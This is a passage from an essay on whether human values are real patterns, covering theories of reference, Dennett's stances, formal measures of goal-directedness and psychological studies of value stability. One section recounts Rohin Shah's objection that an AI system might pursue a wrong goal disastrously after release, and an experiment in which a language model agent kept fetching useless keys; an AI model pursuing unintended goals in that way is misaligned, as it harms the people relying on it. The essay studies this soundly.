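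In one theory of reference, a word refers to whatever fits most of the descriptions people associate with it. If nothing fits, the word refers to nothing. Stich warns that a strict version of this theory would imply that far too many things don't exist, because every theory we now accept probably contains some mistakes. In a rival theory, a word refers to whatever people originally attached it to, and later speakers inherit the connection. Stich's example is Jonah. If the biblical story grew out of the less remarkable life of a real man, then "Jonah" refers to that man, though he never spent three days inside a fish. Lycan prefers this second theory, and expects "belief" to refer to some real inner state that may have few of the features we now ascribe to it. Stich, writing with Ramsey and Garon, had earlier objected that this theory could be used to defend the existence of almost anything.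 We could say that phlogiston exists, that it is the gas we now call oxygen, and that the early chemists were wrong about many of its properties. The three concluded that the right theory must lie somewhere between the two. In the 1991 paper, Stich calls that reply a mistake because it assumed that there is a right theory for such cases.

The choice matters for values too. If the word "value" has to refer to something that fits most of Turchin's description (finite, stable, simple and morally good), it probably refers to nothing. But if people learned the word from cases like Ann's, and it refers to whatever makes her go to bed early, buy curtains and complain about coffee, then it refers to something, even if that thing is messy and changes over time. Turchin and his critics could agree about all that happens in Ann and still disagree about whether to call any of it a value.

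Stich thinks such cases have no correct answer, and he suggests an experiment to support this view. We take a theory we believe, imagine replacing its claims one by one, and ask at each stage whether its central term still refers to anything. In his experience, most people stop having clear intuitions once the theory is seriously mistaken, though he admits he lacks the data to establish this. He adds that even a definite answer would be of little interest, because our ordinary notion of reference is only one of many possible ways to connect words with things.

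Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, also find a gap in both sides' arguments. An eliminativist concludes that there are no beliefs because, on one theory of reference, the word "belief" refers to nothing. Lycan uses a different theory, on which the word does refer, to conclude that beliefs exist. Both arguments rely on the seemingly trivial principle that a thing is a belief if and only if the word "belief" refers to it. Since the two theories differ on what the word refers to, at most one of them can satisfy this principle, and neither side has shown that its own theory does.

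Stich may exaggerate how often our intuitions fail. The theory of phlogiston was seriously mistaken, and few people hesitate to say that there is no phlogiston. They say so with good reason, because oxygen doesn't do what phlogiston was supposed to do. It joins a burning object instead of leaving it. Molecular motion, by contrast, does nearly everything that temperature was supposed to do. But many cases lie between these two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reduction and elimination as the ends of a continuum, and notes that scientists have often heavily reworked a flawed theory, keeping some of the things it described and dropping others.

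Even without a theory of reference, we can make progress by asking what values are supposed to do and whether anything in people does it. A value is supposed to last from one occasion to the next, affect many different choices, make a person look for a new method when the old one fails, and leave her dissatisfied when she loses what she cared about. Something in Ann might do all or only some of this, and it might do so for her health but not for honesty, which she also claims to value.

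The argument from normality establishes that any theory without values must still predict the behaviour that values explain, just as Lavoisier's theory explained combustion without phlogiston. It must predict that Ann goes to bed at ten, that she will give up a film for the sake of sleep but stay up late for her sister's wedding, and that she will buy the curtains when the lamp goes up. Calling her values an illusion doesn't explain any of that. If someone does produce a theory that explains it, that theory may contain nothing that resembles a value.

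## How can something exist at one level of description and not at another?

Ann might have values even if a correct theory of her brain contained nothing that resembles a value. Dennett offers an explanation of how this could be true. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do, which he calls stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics, as we would for a rock sliding down a slope. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its makers intended. Most people use computers this way, knowing how to close a window but not what the transistors are doing. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. Ann's sister does this when she works out what Ann ought to want and, given what Ann has seen and heard, what Ann ought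 to believe, and then predicts that Ann will act accordingly.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives the example of throwing a brick at someone. We can easily predict that she will duck, because she sees the brick and doesn't want it to hit her. Nobody could predict this by tracing light from the brick to her eye and signals from her eye to her muscles. But the easier methods can fail where physics doesn't. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a LessWrong summary of Dennett's position, points out that we can't predict from a computer's design what it will do in liquid helium.

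Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to show what changes between levels. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next tick, and otherwise it will be off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid's future perfectly.

In Conway's Game of Life, an arrangement of five cells called the glider reappears after four ticks one square further along a diagonal. The cells themselves don't move, and a list of their states wouldn't include the glider. Yet someone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in 400 ticks without working out the ticks between, provided nothing gets in its way. People have also proved that gliders and similar parts could form a working computer on a grid of roughly ten trillion cells. If that computer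 ran a chess program, a chess player could guess its next move without tracking any cells.

So one correct description of the grid can include gliders while another leaves them out. That doesn't yet show that gliders are more than a way of describing the grid.

### Measuring a pattern in bits

Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing them bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. He takes this criterion from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing shorter than the series itself will reproduce it.

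Suppose Ann's sister keeps a record of 1,000 occasions on which Ann could have tea or coffee, and wants to send it to a friend exactly. She could write 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, which takes 1,000 bits. But if Ann chose tea 900 times, her sister can first send the rule "she prefers tea", with its success rate, and then use a code that spends few bits on expected choices and more on surprises. In the best such code, an outcome with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. Each tea then costs about 0.152 bits and each coffee about 3.322. (A choice can cost less than one bit because the code handles many choices together.) The total is

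900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322 ≈ 469 bits,

plus a little for the rule. By Dennett's criterion, Ann's preference for tea is a real pattern. A rule that was right only half the time would save nothing.

Now suppose that the sister also noted which drink was nearer, and that Ann took the nearer one 880 times. The rule "she takes what is nearer" brings the record down to

880 × 0.184 + 120 × 3.059 ≈ 529 bits.

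This takes 60 more bits than the rule about tea, but still far fewer than 1,000. Both patterns are real, and they seem to imply quite different things about what Ann wants.

The figure of 529 assumes that the friend already knows where the drinks stood. If tea was nearer on 820 of the 1,000 occasions, sending him the layout as well would take about 680 more bits, and the rule would save nothing overall. The length of a description therefore depends on what the receiver already has. Manolo Martínez and a colleague in Barcelona allow for this by basing their criterion for real patterns on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data when given other data.

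Dennett expects people to find competing patterns in the same data. He imagines Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern that often fails, while Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown says his own pattern is more real. Jones replies that his must be real too, since he is getting rich from it. Both will beat chance as long as they allow for their error rates when they choose their odds.

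We can improve on the two rules about Ann as Brown improved on Jones. Suppose she took tea on 800 of the 820 occasions when it was nearer. To fit the totals, she must then have taken tea on 100 of the 180 occasions when coffee was nearer. A rule with separate odds for the two layouts costs about 314 bits, which is less than either rule alone. It also shows that Ann didn't care only about distance, because she took nearby coffee less reliably than nearby tea. But we still can't tell from this rule whether she dislikes crossing the kitchen or fails to notice the further cup.

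Dennett thinks some disagreements of this kind have no answer. Two people might interpret a woman called Ella differently and have predicted her behaviour equally well so far, yet disagree about whether she will kill herself. If she does, the one who predicted she wouldn't can treat that failure as noise, as the other did with earlier failures. There may then be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs. The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner has applied this idea to human values. Dennett still rejects some interpretations because they can be defended only with increasingly absurd excuses, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates.

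### When is a goal the better description?

A short description needn't mention goals. The orbits of planets can be described very briefly, and nobody thinks that planets want anything. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) therefore uses a calculation to choose between stances. It describes a "device" by how it responds to its inputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues.

Their informal examples come from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so we would still need physics. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, can play well without looking ahead. Listing its numerical weights would take far longer than saying "it wants to win",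 so something that only reacts can still be easier to predict as an agent.

The calculation starts from even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over the possible goals and over how often an agent might slip. M_d is the probability of the same behaviour, averaged over the possible devices. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four balloons, which were the candidate goals. The candidate devices set each move based on the previous move and whatever was in front of them, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules.

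| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Made for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

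Each score is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, so a lower score is better. For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the gap between the two scores means the agent description is about 940 times as probable as the device description.

The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because the calculation let agents switch goals. If agents can't switch goals, its agent score rises to 92.1 and it looks more like a device. Similarly, an observer who assumes Ann has one fixed goal could mistake a change of mind for having no goal at all.

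The wall-follower's result is less convincing because the four candidate goals didn't include avoiding walls, which someone might say it wanted to do. The experiment therefore never compared that goal with the device rules. A longer list of goals would create another problem. If the descriptions could be any computer program, a device program could contain a complete goal-seeking agent with a fixed amount of extra code, and longer observation would do little to distinguish device descriptions from agent descriptions. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing each description for computing time as well as length.

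### How much does a goal help us predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask a related question: how much better than chance can we predict something if we assume that it has a particular goal? For a single decision, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, comes to

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n)].

Here a is the action taken and n is the number of actions available. The model π_β gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × U), where U is how well the action serves the goal. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the actions that best serve the goal become more likely.

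Their main example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose that the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and that cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69.

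If we treat tea as Ann's goal, her score is 0.53 bits per choice. Over 1,000 choices that is 531 bits, the same number her sister saved by using the rule about tea. In this simple case, the measure is Dennett's idea of compression applied to goals.

But Ann's score means less than the mouse's. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any completely regular behaviour gets the maximum score if we treat the actions themselves as the goal, and "choosing tea" is both Ann's action and her supposed goal. The mouse has to move differently when the cheese changes sides. To test Ann in the same way, her sister could keep swapping the cups and see whether Ann still reaches for the tea.

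In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a small grid with a cliff along one edge and gradually enlarged the goal area. Even the best possible behaviour then scored lower for that goal, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. Likewise, Ann's tea drinking is stronger evidence that she wants tea if she has to go out in the rain for milk.

The measure is also zero for anything a person can't affect, such as Ann's hope that strangers she will never meet are happy. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal isn't evidence that the goal doesn't exist.

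Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason they give is that goals can always be more or less specific. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only an end to its hunger. They also imagine two mice that must each guess what the other will do, so that each guess depends on the other. The usual causal diagrams don't allow such loops, and the methods that do allow them quickly come to require too much computation.

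The second problem is serious for anyone studying people, because people constantly react to each other. The first seems less damaging. We can find out a good deal about what the mouse wants by offering it different foods when it is hungry and when it is full. There will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, but a doctor can likewise find that Ann is allergic to peanuts without testing every variety.

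### Are values only useful fictions?

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which one critic, Peter Smith, thought were useful fictions and another, Fred Dretske, thought were perfectly real. Dennett answers with a point that nobody would bother to call real, the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost. We can define this point as exactly as a centre of gravity, but it doesn't help us explain anything, whereas centres of gravity help us represent real forces.

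The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stricter view, that beliefs and desires are real only if they are structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". If he is right, the pattern Ann's sister sees in Ann's behaviour is an imprecise version of a much cleaner pattern in Ann's brain.

Dennett replies that order in behaviour can have another source. He produced one set of pictures by printing neat black bars and adding random dots. For another, he started with loose clusters of dots and repeatedly changed small patches to the majority colour until edges appeared. Both methods produce bars, but he printed the bars directly only in the first. Similarly, birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing them. This shows that we can't infer from Ann's behaviour that she has a separate record of her concern for sleep. She might still have one, so the argument doesn't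 refute Fodor.

Dennett also argues that patterns of this kind cause things, which a fiction can't do. He considers a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window in New York, and the same sign in Tokyo. To predict how many people will come in, knowing what they will take the sign to mean helps more than knowing its colour or typeface. We can change the meaning and watch the crowd change, which is how we test for causes elsewhere. If Ann changes her drink when she learns that it keeps her awake, and people who don't mind lying awake keep theirs, then her concern for sleep makes a difference that we can test.

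### Does it depend on who is looking?

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* says that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every human action from physics and so would never need to treat us as having beliefs. The essay adds that how well the intentional stance works for a given observer is still an objective fact. In Dennett's view, the Martians would be missing a pattern that really exists.

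Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) develop this more systematically in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that we can't decide whether something meets any of these four conditions without first making a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. For goals, we have to choose a principle about which ones are meaningful. Without one, we could say that a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They note that even a causal test for agents by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) depends on which variables the researcher includes.

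Abel and colleagues are right that a frame is needed, but they also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which doesn't follow. Once someone has chosen a frame, the facts determine the answer, as they did for the surveyors who counted mountains by different rules. Frames can also be better or worse, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing between them by how well they predict or explain. Calling the rock a successful impersonator of rocks, for example, adds nothing to what physics already predicts.

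An observer could still cheat by putting the pattern into the interpretation. With a long enough codebook, someone could read a game of chess into the cracks of a wall. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) guards against this by requiring that a short program be able to carry out the interpretation. The codebook fails because it has to contain the whole game. Even with this requirement, many patterns will qualify. McAllister (2026) points out in *Is any pattern nonreal?* that data exhibit many patterns, and that we need a way to tell which are evidence of a phenomenon in the world.

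### What happens in a new situation?

In the discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised an objection by asking why a pattern should continue.

 

Shah mostly accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by "agent". But people who argue that AI is dangerous predict that a system will do something new and disastrous after its release because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If "pursuing a goal" means only that the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour well, the stance's past success gives us no reason to expect the prediction of disaster to hold, because nobody has observed the system in a situation where it could cause human extinction.

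The objection applies equally to Ann. She made all 1,000 choices in her own kitchen, and we can't tell from a saving of 531 bits what she would do if tea cost £20 a cup. Someone replied to Shah that we can require a description in terms of goals to work in new situations too. That is reasonable, but we would still need grounds for thinking a particular description meets the requirement. Shah would look for those grounds in how the system works inside, how its training shapes it, or trends in what similar systems do. We trust a glider to keep going because we know the rule for the cells, and we can use the same rule to work out what will destroy it.

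Experiments can provide some of these grounds. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, navigate small text mazes towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

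The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another maze, with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key in 67% of runs. Anyone who had watched only the mazes with doors could have concluded that the model wanted keys purely as a means to the goal. The result comes from one fairly small model, and the instructions explained the symbol for a key, which may have made keys seem important. But the new mazes made it possible to distinguish wanting keys purely as a means from wanting them even when they were useless.

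Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, and used them to recover a rough map of the maze and some of the moves the model was planning. The model's actions broadly fitted that map. This kind of evidence helps address Shah's objection because it concerns what produces the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

### Which patterns should count as values?

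A supposed value that doesn't shorten any description of what a person does, says or feels is like Dennett's lost-sock centre. But Ann's habit of taking the nearer cup also shortens a description, so shortening a description isn't enough to make something a value.

It should pass the decaffeinated tea test, in which a person who learns something new changes their means. It should also be worth some extra trouble, so if Ann's sister puts the tea on a high shelf, Ann should still reach for it.

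A value should shorten the description of many kinds of choice. "She prefers tea" helps with one record, while "She cares about sleep" may help with records of her drinks, bedtimes, the films she turns down and the curtains she buys, though her sister has to send that rule only once. This is a good reason to call her concern for sleep a value and her liking for tea a preference.

The pattern should then predict choices that were not used to find it, preferably in situations where rival descriptions make different predictions. It should also persist under pressure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores an AI system's purpose partly by whether its goal remains stable when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. A system near the bottom of the scale can restate its goal but is easy to divert.

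It is harder to say how long a value has to last. If Ann made one choice a day, her 1,000 choices would cover nearly three years. But if her liking for tea disappeared the following week, it would be a poor basis for deciding what to stock in her kitchen when she is old.

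## How stable are people's values when they are measured?

When psychologists question the same people years apart, most still rank their values in a similar order. In studies of single choices, however, people often choose differently when the question changes slightly. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they describe people at different levels of detail. The first is about broad values such as security and tradition, while the second is about specific decisions, such as which of two bets to take. A person's conduct in one situation, such as whether she stops to help a stranger, falls between these levels.

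Most of the evidence consists of correlations. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people how much they value security, and ask them again ten years later. A correlation of 1 would mean that people had kept their positions relative to each other, and 0 would mean that the first answers didn't help predict the second. The correlation could still be 1 if everyone had come to value security more by the same amount, so it wouldn't show that nobody had changed.

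### Broad values over many years

Psychologists use Shalom Schwartz's theory of values more than any other. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), he describes values as mental representations of the goals people need to survive, cooperate and keep their groups going. His original list has ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people one knows), tradition, conformity and security. A newer version divides them into 19.

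The latest questionnaire describes 57 people in a sentence each, with three sentences for every value. One woman thinks it is important to have a good time, and another thinks it is important never to annoy anyone. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, so they needn't have thought about their values in the abstract. Some people give high ratings to nearly everyone, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings to see which values matter most to her. The sentences avoid particular settings, so Ann might rate how similar she is to someone who cares about safety, but none of the sentences mention caffeine.

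Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbours, such as power and achievement, can motivate the same act, while values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, tend to conflict. Researchers can test this arrangement by checking whether the correlations between one value and the others fall steadily towards the far side of the circle and then rise again on the way back.

The questionnaire itself works in many places. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed answers from 53,472 people and found that the questionnaire reliably measured 15 of the 19 values in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) could measure all 19 among 9,590 people in China.

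The evidence for the circle is more mixed. Many researchers have looked for it with a statistical method that maps the values, but this method tends to produce circles. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) applied a stricter test to 318 correlation tables from 251,239 people. They grouped tables with similar patterns into eight clusters. Three clusters fitted the circle well, and two clearly didn't because the values formed two opposing groups instead. One of these two consisted mostly of Eastern European surveys, but other surveys from the same region were in a cluster that fitted the circle better, so region alone can't explain the difference.

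Schwartz also says that the circle is a continuum, which researchers can divide into as many values as they find useful. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that studies of European Social Survey data could distinguish only seven. We therefore shouldn't expect to discover that people have exactly ten values, or exactly 19, because the count depends on the rule researchers choose. But the order of the values around the circle is a fact about people wherever the data fit that order.

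Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. For a typical value, people's scores in 2008 had a correlation of 0.53 with their scores in 2009 and 0.44 with their scores in 2020. People's priorities are unlikely to have changed enough in one year to explain a correlation as low as 0.53, so most of the gap between 0.53 and 1 probably comes from measurement error, such as careless answers. If all of it does, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a rough estimate of 0.83 for the correlation between people's underlying values in 2008 and 2020. This estimate is too high if some people's values really did change in the first year.

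Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked nine values at the beginning and end of the study. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.61. Half the participants had correlations above 0.70, but a quarter were below 0.47, and a few had almost reversed their order. Millennials, the youngest generation in the study, averaged 0.48, compared with 0.64 for baby boomers. Over the twelve years, millennials came to care less about power and stimulation and more about security.

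Other surveys show a similar pattern. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* uses German data on people first surveyed at about age 21. Correlations between successive surveys started at around 0.50 and mostly rose as participants reached their forties. In *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, correlations between two surveys ranged from 0.71 to 0.78, and average scores hardly changed.

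Stable answers matter little unless they are related to behaviour. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Bardi and Schwartz found that people who value tradition or stimulation highly are much more likely to behave accordingly. The relation was moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. It may be weak for benevolence because most people help their friends whether or not they rank benevolence near the top of their values.

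Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, propose that a value has more influence on people who consider it very important. If so, an average over everyone would understate its influence on them. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, tested whether this lasts in samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults. Behaviour one and two years later, including donations to charity, correlated significantly more strongly with highly important values than with less important ones.

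Most such studies rely on what people say they do. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* warns that this may exaggerate the relation between values and behaviour. Someone who thinks of herself as generous may rate generosity highly and also remember giving often, and the two answers would then agree because both reflect how she sees herself. Reported donations are a better test than vague reports of kindness, and bank records would be better than either.

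### What happens in a single situation

In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson published *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, an experiment with students at Princeton Theological Seminary. They sent each student to another building to give a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on careers for seminarians. They told some students they were already late, others to go straight over, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

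Among the 40 students, 63% of those with time to spare offered some help, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those who were late. The students' answers to questionnaires about their religion didn't predict who would stop. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, although 53% of those about to discuss the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 29% of the others. With only 40 students, it's hard to tell whether that gap was real or due to chance. In a 1975 reanalysis, Anthony Greenwald argued that the data favoured an effect of the parable.

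Turchin counts experiments of this kind against the existence of values. But the late students had a reason to keep walking, because the experimenters were relying on them to arrive. Darley and Batson thought that this conflict might explain the students' behaviour better than callousness, and that some were too rushed to notice they had a moral decision to make. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes how important a value is to a person in general from how important it is to her at a particular moment. A seminarian could care a great deal about helping people and still walk past one of them. If he walked past everyone who needed help, even when he wasn't in a hurry, we would have to conclude that he didn't care a great deal about helping.

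Walter Mischel had already raised the general problem in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He surveyed studies that used personality tests to predict what people did in particular situations, and found that the correlations rarely exceeded about 0.3, which accounts for only 9% of the variation in behaviour. Many psychologists took 0.3 as an upper limit and concluded that situations matter far more than character.

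David Funder and Daniel Ozer questioned the second half of that conclusion in 1983. They converted the results of several famous experiments on the power of situations into correlations. The correlation for hurry among the seminarians was about 0.39, which accounts for roughly 15% of the variation. So the situation also left most of the variation unexplained, and its advantage over character was smaller than people had assumed.

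Seymour Epstein gave a different reply in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979). He found that people's feelings and behaviour on one day often did not predict those on another day well, but that averages over many days were highly predictable. This was true of objective records as well as of people's ratings of themselves and each other.

A standard formula shows why. If single acts have a correlation of r with each other, then two separate averages of k acts each have a correlation of

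k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Suppose the correlation between single acts, r, is 0.2. The correlation between two averages of five acts is then about 0.56, and between two averages of 20 acts it is about 0.83. Averaging mostly cancels out accidents such as a late bus or a headache, because they push single acts in different directions, and it keeps whatever the acts have in common.

Epstein's reply is a weaker defence of questionnaires. If a questionnaire score has a correlation of 0.2 with single acts, and the acts also have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the score's correlation with an average of 20 acts is about 0.41. That is twice its correlation with a single act, but only half the correlation between that average and an average of 20 other acts. Ann's sister would predict Ann's behaviour better by remembering what Ann has done than by giving her a questionnaire.

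The Stanford Prison Experiment, a famous demonstration of the power of situations, has lost much of its standing. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and stopped the study after six days because some of the guards had become cruel. For decades, textbooks presented this as proof that ordinary people turn into whatever their roles require. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier used archival recordings and documents to show that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners and what results they hoped for. The guards may have been following instructions, or trying to help with what they thought was a worthwhile study, so the experiment is poor evidence that a role can erase a person's values.

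### Are single choices made up on the spot?

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often prefer one bet to another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected the psychologists had been careless, and in 1979 they repeated the work with real money. In one pair, the safer bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier bet had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average.

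Grether and Plott asked people to choose between such bets and to name the lowest price they would sell each one for. When people chose the safer bet, they gave the riskier bet a higher price 56% of the time without real payments, and 70% of the time with them. The usual explanation is that people think mainly about the odds when they choose, but start from the size of the prize when they name a price.

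Preference reversals can cost people money. Suppose Ann prefers the safer bet but values it at $4, and values the riskier one at $6. A trader sells her the riskier bet for $6, exchanges it for the safer one, which she prefers, and then buys the safer one back for $4. She is $2 poorer and has no bet. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made trades like this with their participants, most of whom stopped reversing their preferences after a few rounds. So people can learn to make these choices consistent. We can't tell from this whether they discovered what they had wanted all along or just adopted a policy that lost them less money.

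In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found a related pattern, which they called coherent arbitrariness because the amounts people offered for products were arbitrary but the order of those amounts made sense. They asked American business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers and say whether they would pay that many dollars for various products. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with high digits offered much more. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth with the highest digits offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet nearly all the students would pay more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one.

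Later studies have found weaker effects. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported that random numbers had little influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods, while a 2021 meta-analysis of such studies found a moderate effect on average. The original figures are probably too high, but the effect hasn't disappeared. When a large group of laboratories repeated the Tversky and Kahneman experiment that Muehlhauser used, in 36 samples, the wording still changed people's choices, but by about half as much as in the original.

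In a 2005 study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained why they had chosen the face in front of them, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that the face they had really chosen didn't have.

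Hall, Johansson and colleagues later repeated the trick with shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon apple and bitter grapefruit. In another study, researchers secretly reversed two of each person's answers to a survey of moral opinions, and 69% of people missed at least one reversal. Some then argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

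In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the behavioural scientist Nick Chater concludes from research of this kind that people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and values that they consult when they make a choice. He thinks they improvise an answer and then improvise a reason for it. On this view, there is no fact about what Ann really wanted before she chose.

Chater may well be right that people make up their answers on the spot rather than look up their preferences, but those answers can still be stable. If you ask Ann to multiply 17 by 24, she has to work it out, and she will get 408 again tomorrow. Chater also says that people rely on memories of what they did before, so that each improvisation follows earlier ones, as a judge follows precedents. If so, someone who has often gone to bed early for her health has a strong and lasting precedent for doing so again, whether or not we call it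 a hidden value.

The experiments also concentrate on choices between options that are unfamiliar or close in value. The two bets are worth almost the same, and most people have no settled price for a trackball. Nobody has shown that a random number can make people indifferent between keeping a hand and losing it. Choice blindness about faces and jam may show only that people didn't care much which one they got. That explanation is less convincing for the moral survey, which included issues that Swedish newspapers were hotly debating at the time. The survey suggests that people can hold opinions on particular questions much less firmly than their answers imply.

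Failing to notice a swap is different from having no preference. Ann might drink the wrong tea while reading and not realise it. But Johansson and colleagues later found that people who accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. As Chater would expect, the false report had become a precedent for later choices. Asking people what they prefer may therefore create some of the stability that researchers later measure.

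### The same preference measured in different ways

Economists often treat a person's willingness to take risks as a basic fact about her, which should show up in her investments, her driving and her choice of job. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, tested whether this willingness is stable over time and whether different ways of measuring it agree. They combined 358 measures from 57 samples, with 579,114 respondents.

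In some of the measures, people say how willing they are to take risks. In others, they report how often they do risky things, such as smoking or gambling. In the rest, they do tasks with lotteries or a simulated balloon that may burst if they pump it too far. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

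| Measure | Reliability | Average correlation with measures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| What people say about their willingness | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| How often they report risky acts | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| What they do in a task | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The first two kinds of measure are nearly as stable as personality questionnaires. The tasks are far less stable, even though they are the only measures that observe choices directly. Their instability isn't surprising, because they are the most similar of the three to the experiments on bets.

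The average correlation across all pairs of measures was only 0.17, and between different kinds of measures it was about 0.1 or less. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives 0.5 as the usual minimum for measures that claim to capture the same thing. Random error can't fully explain the low correlations. If two measures with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 captured the same preference and differed only through random error, their correlation should be about 0.39, the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

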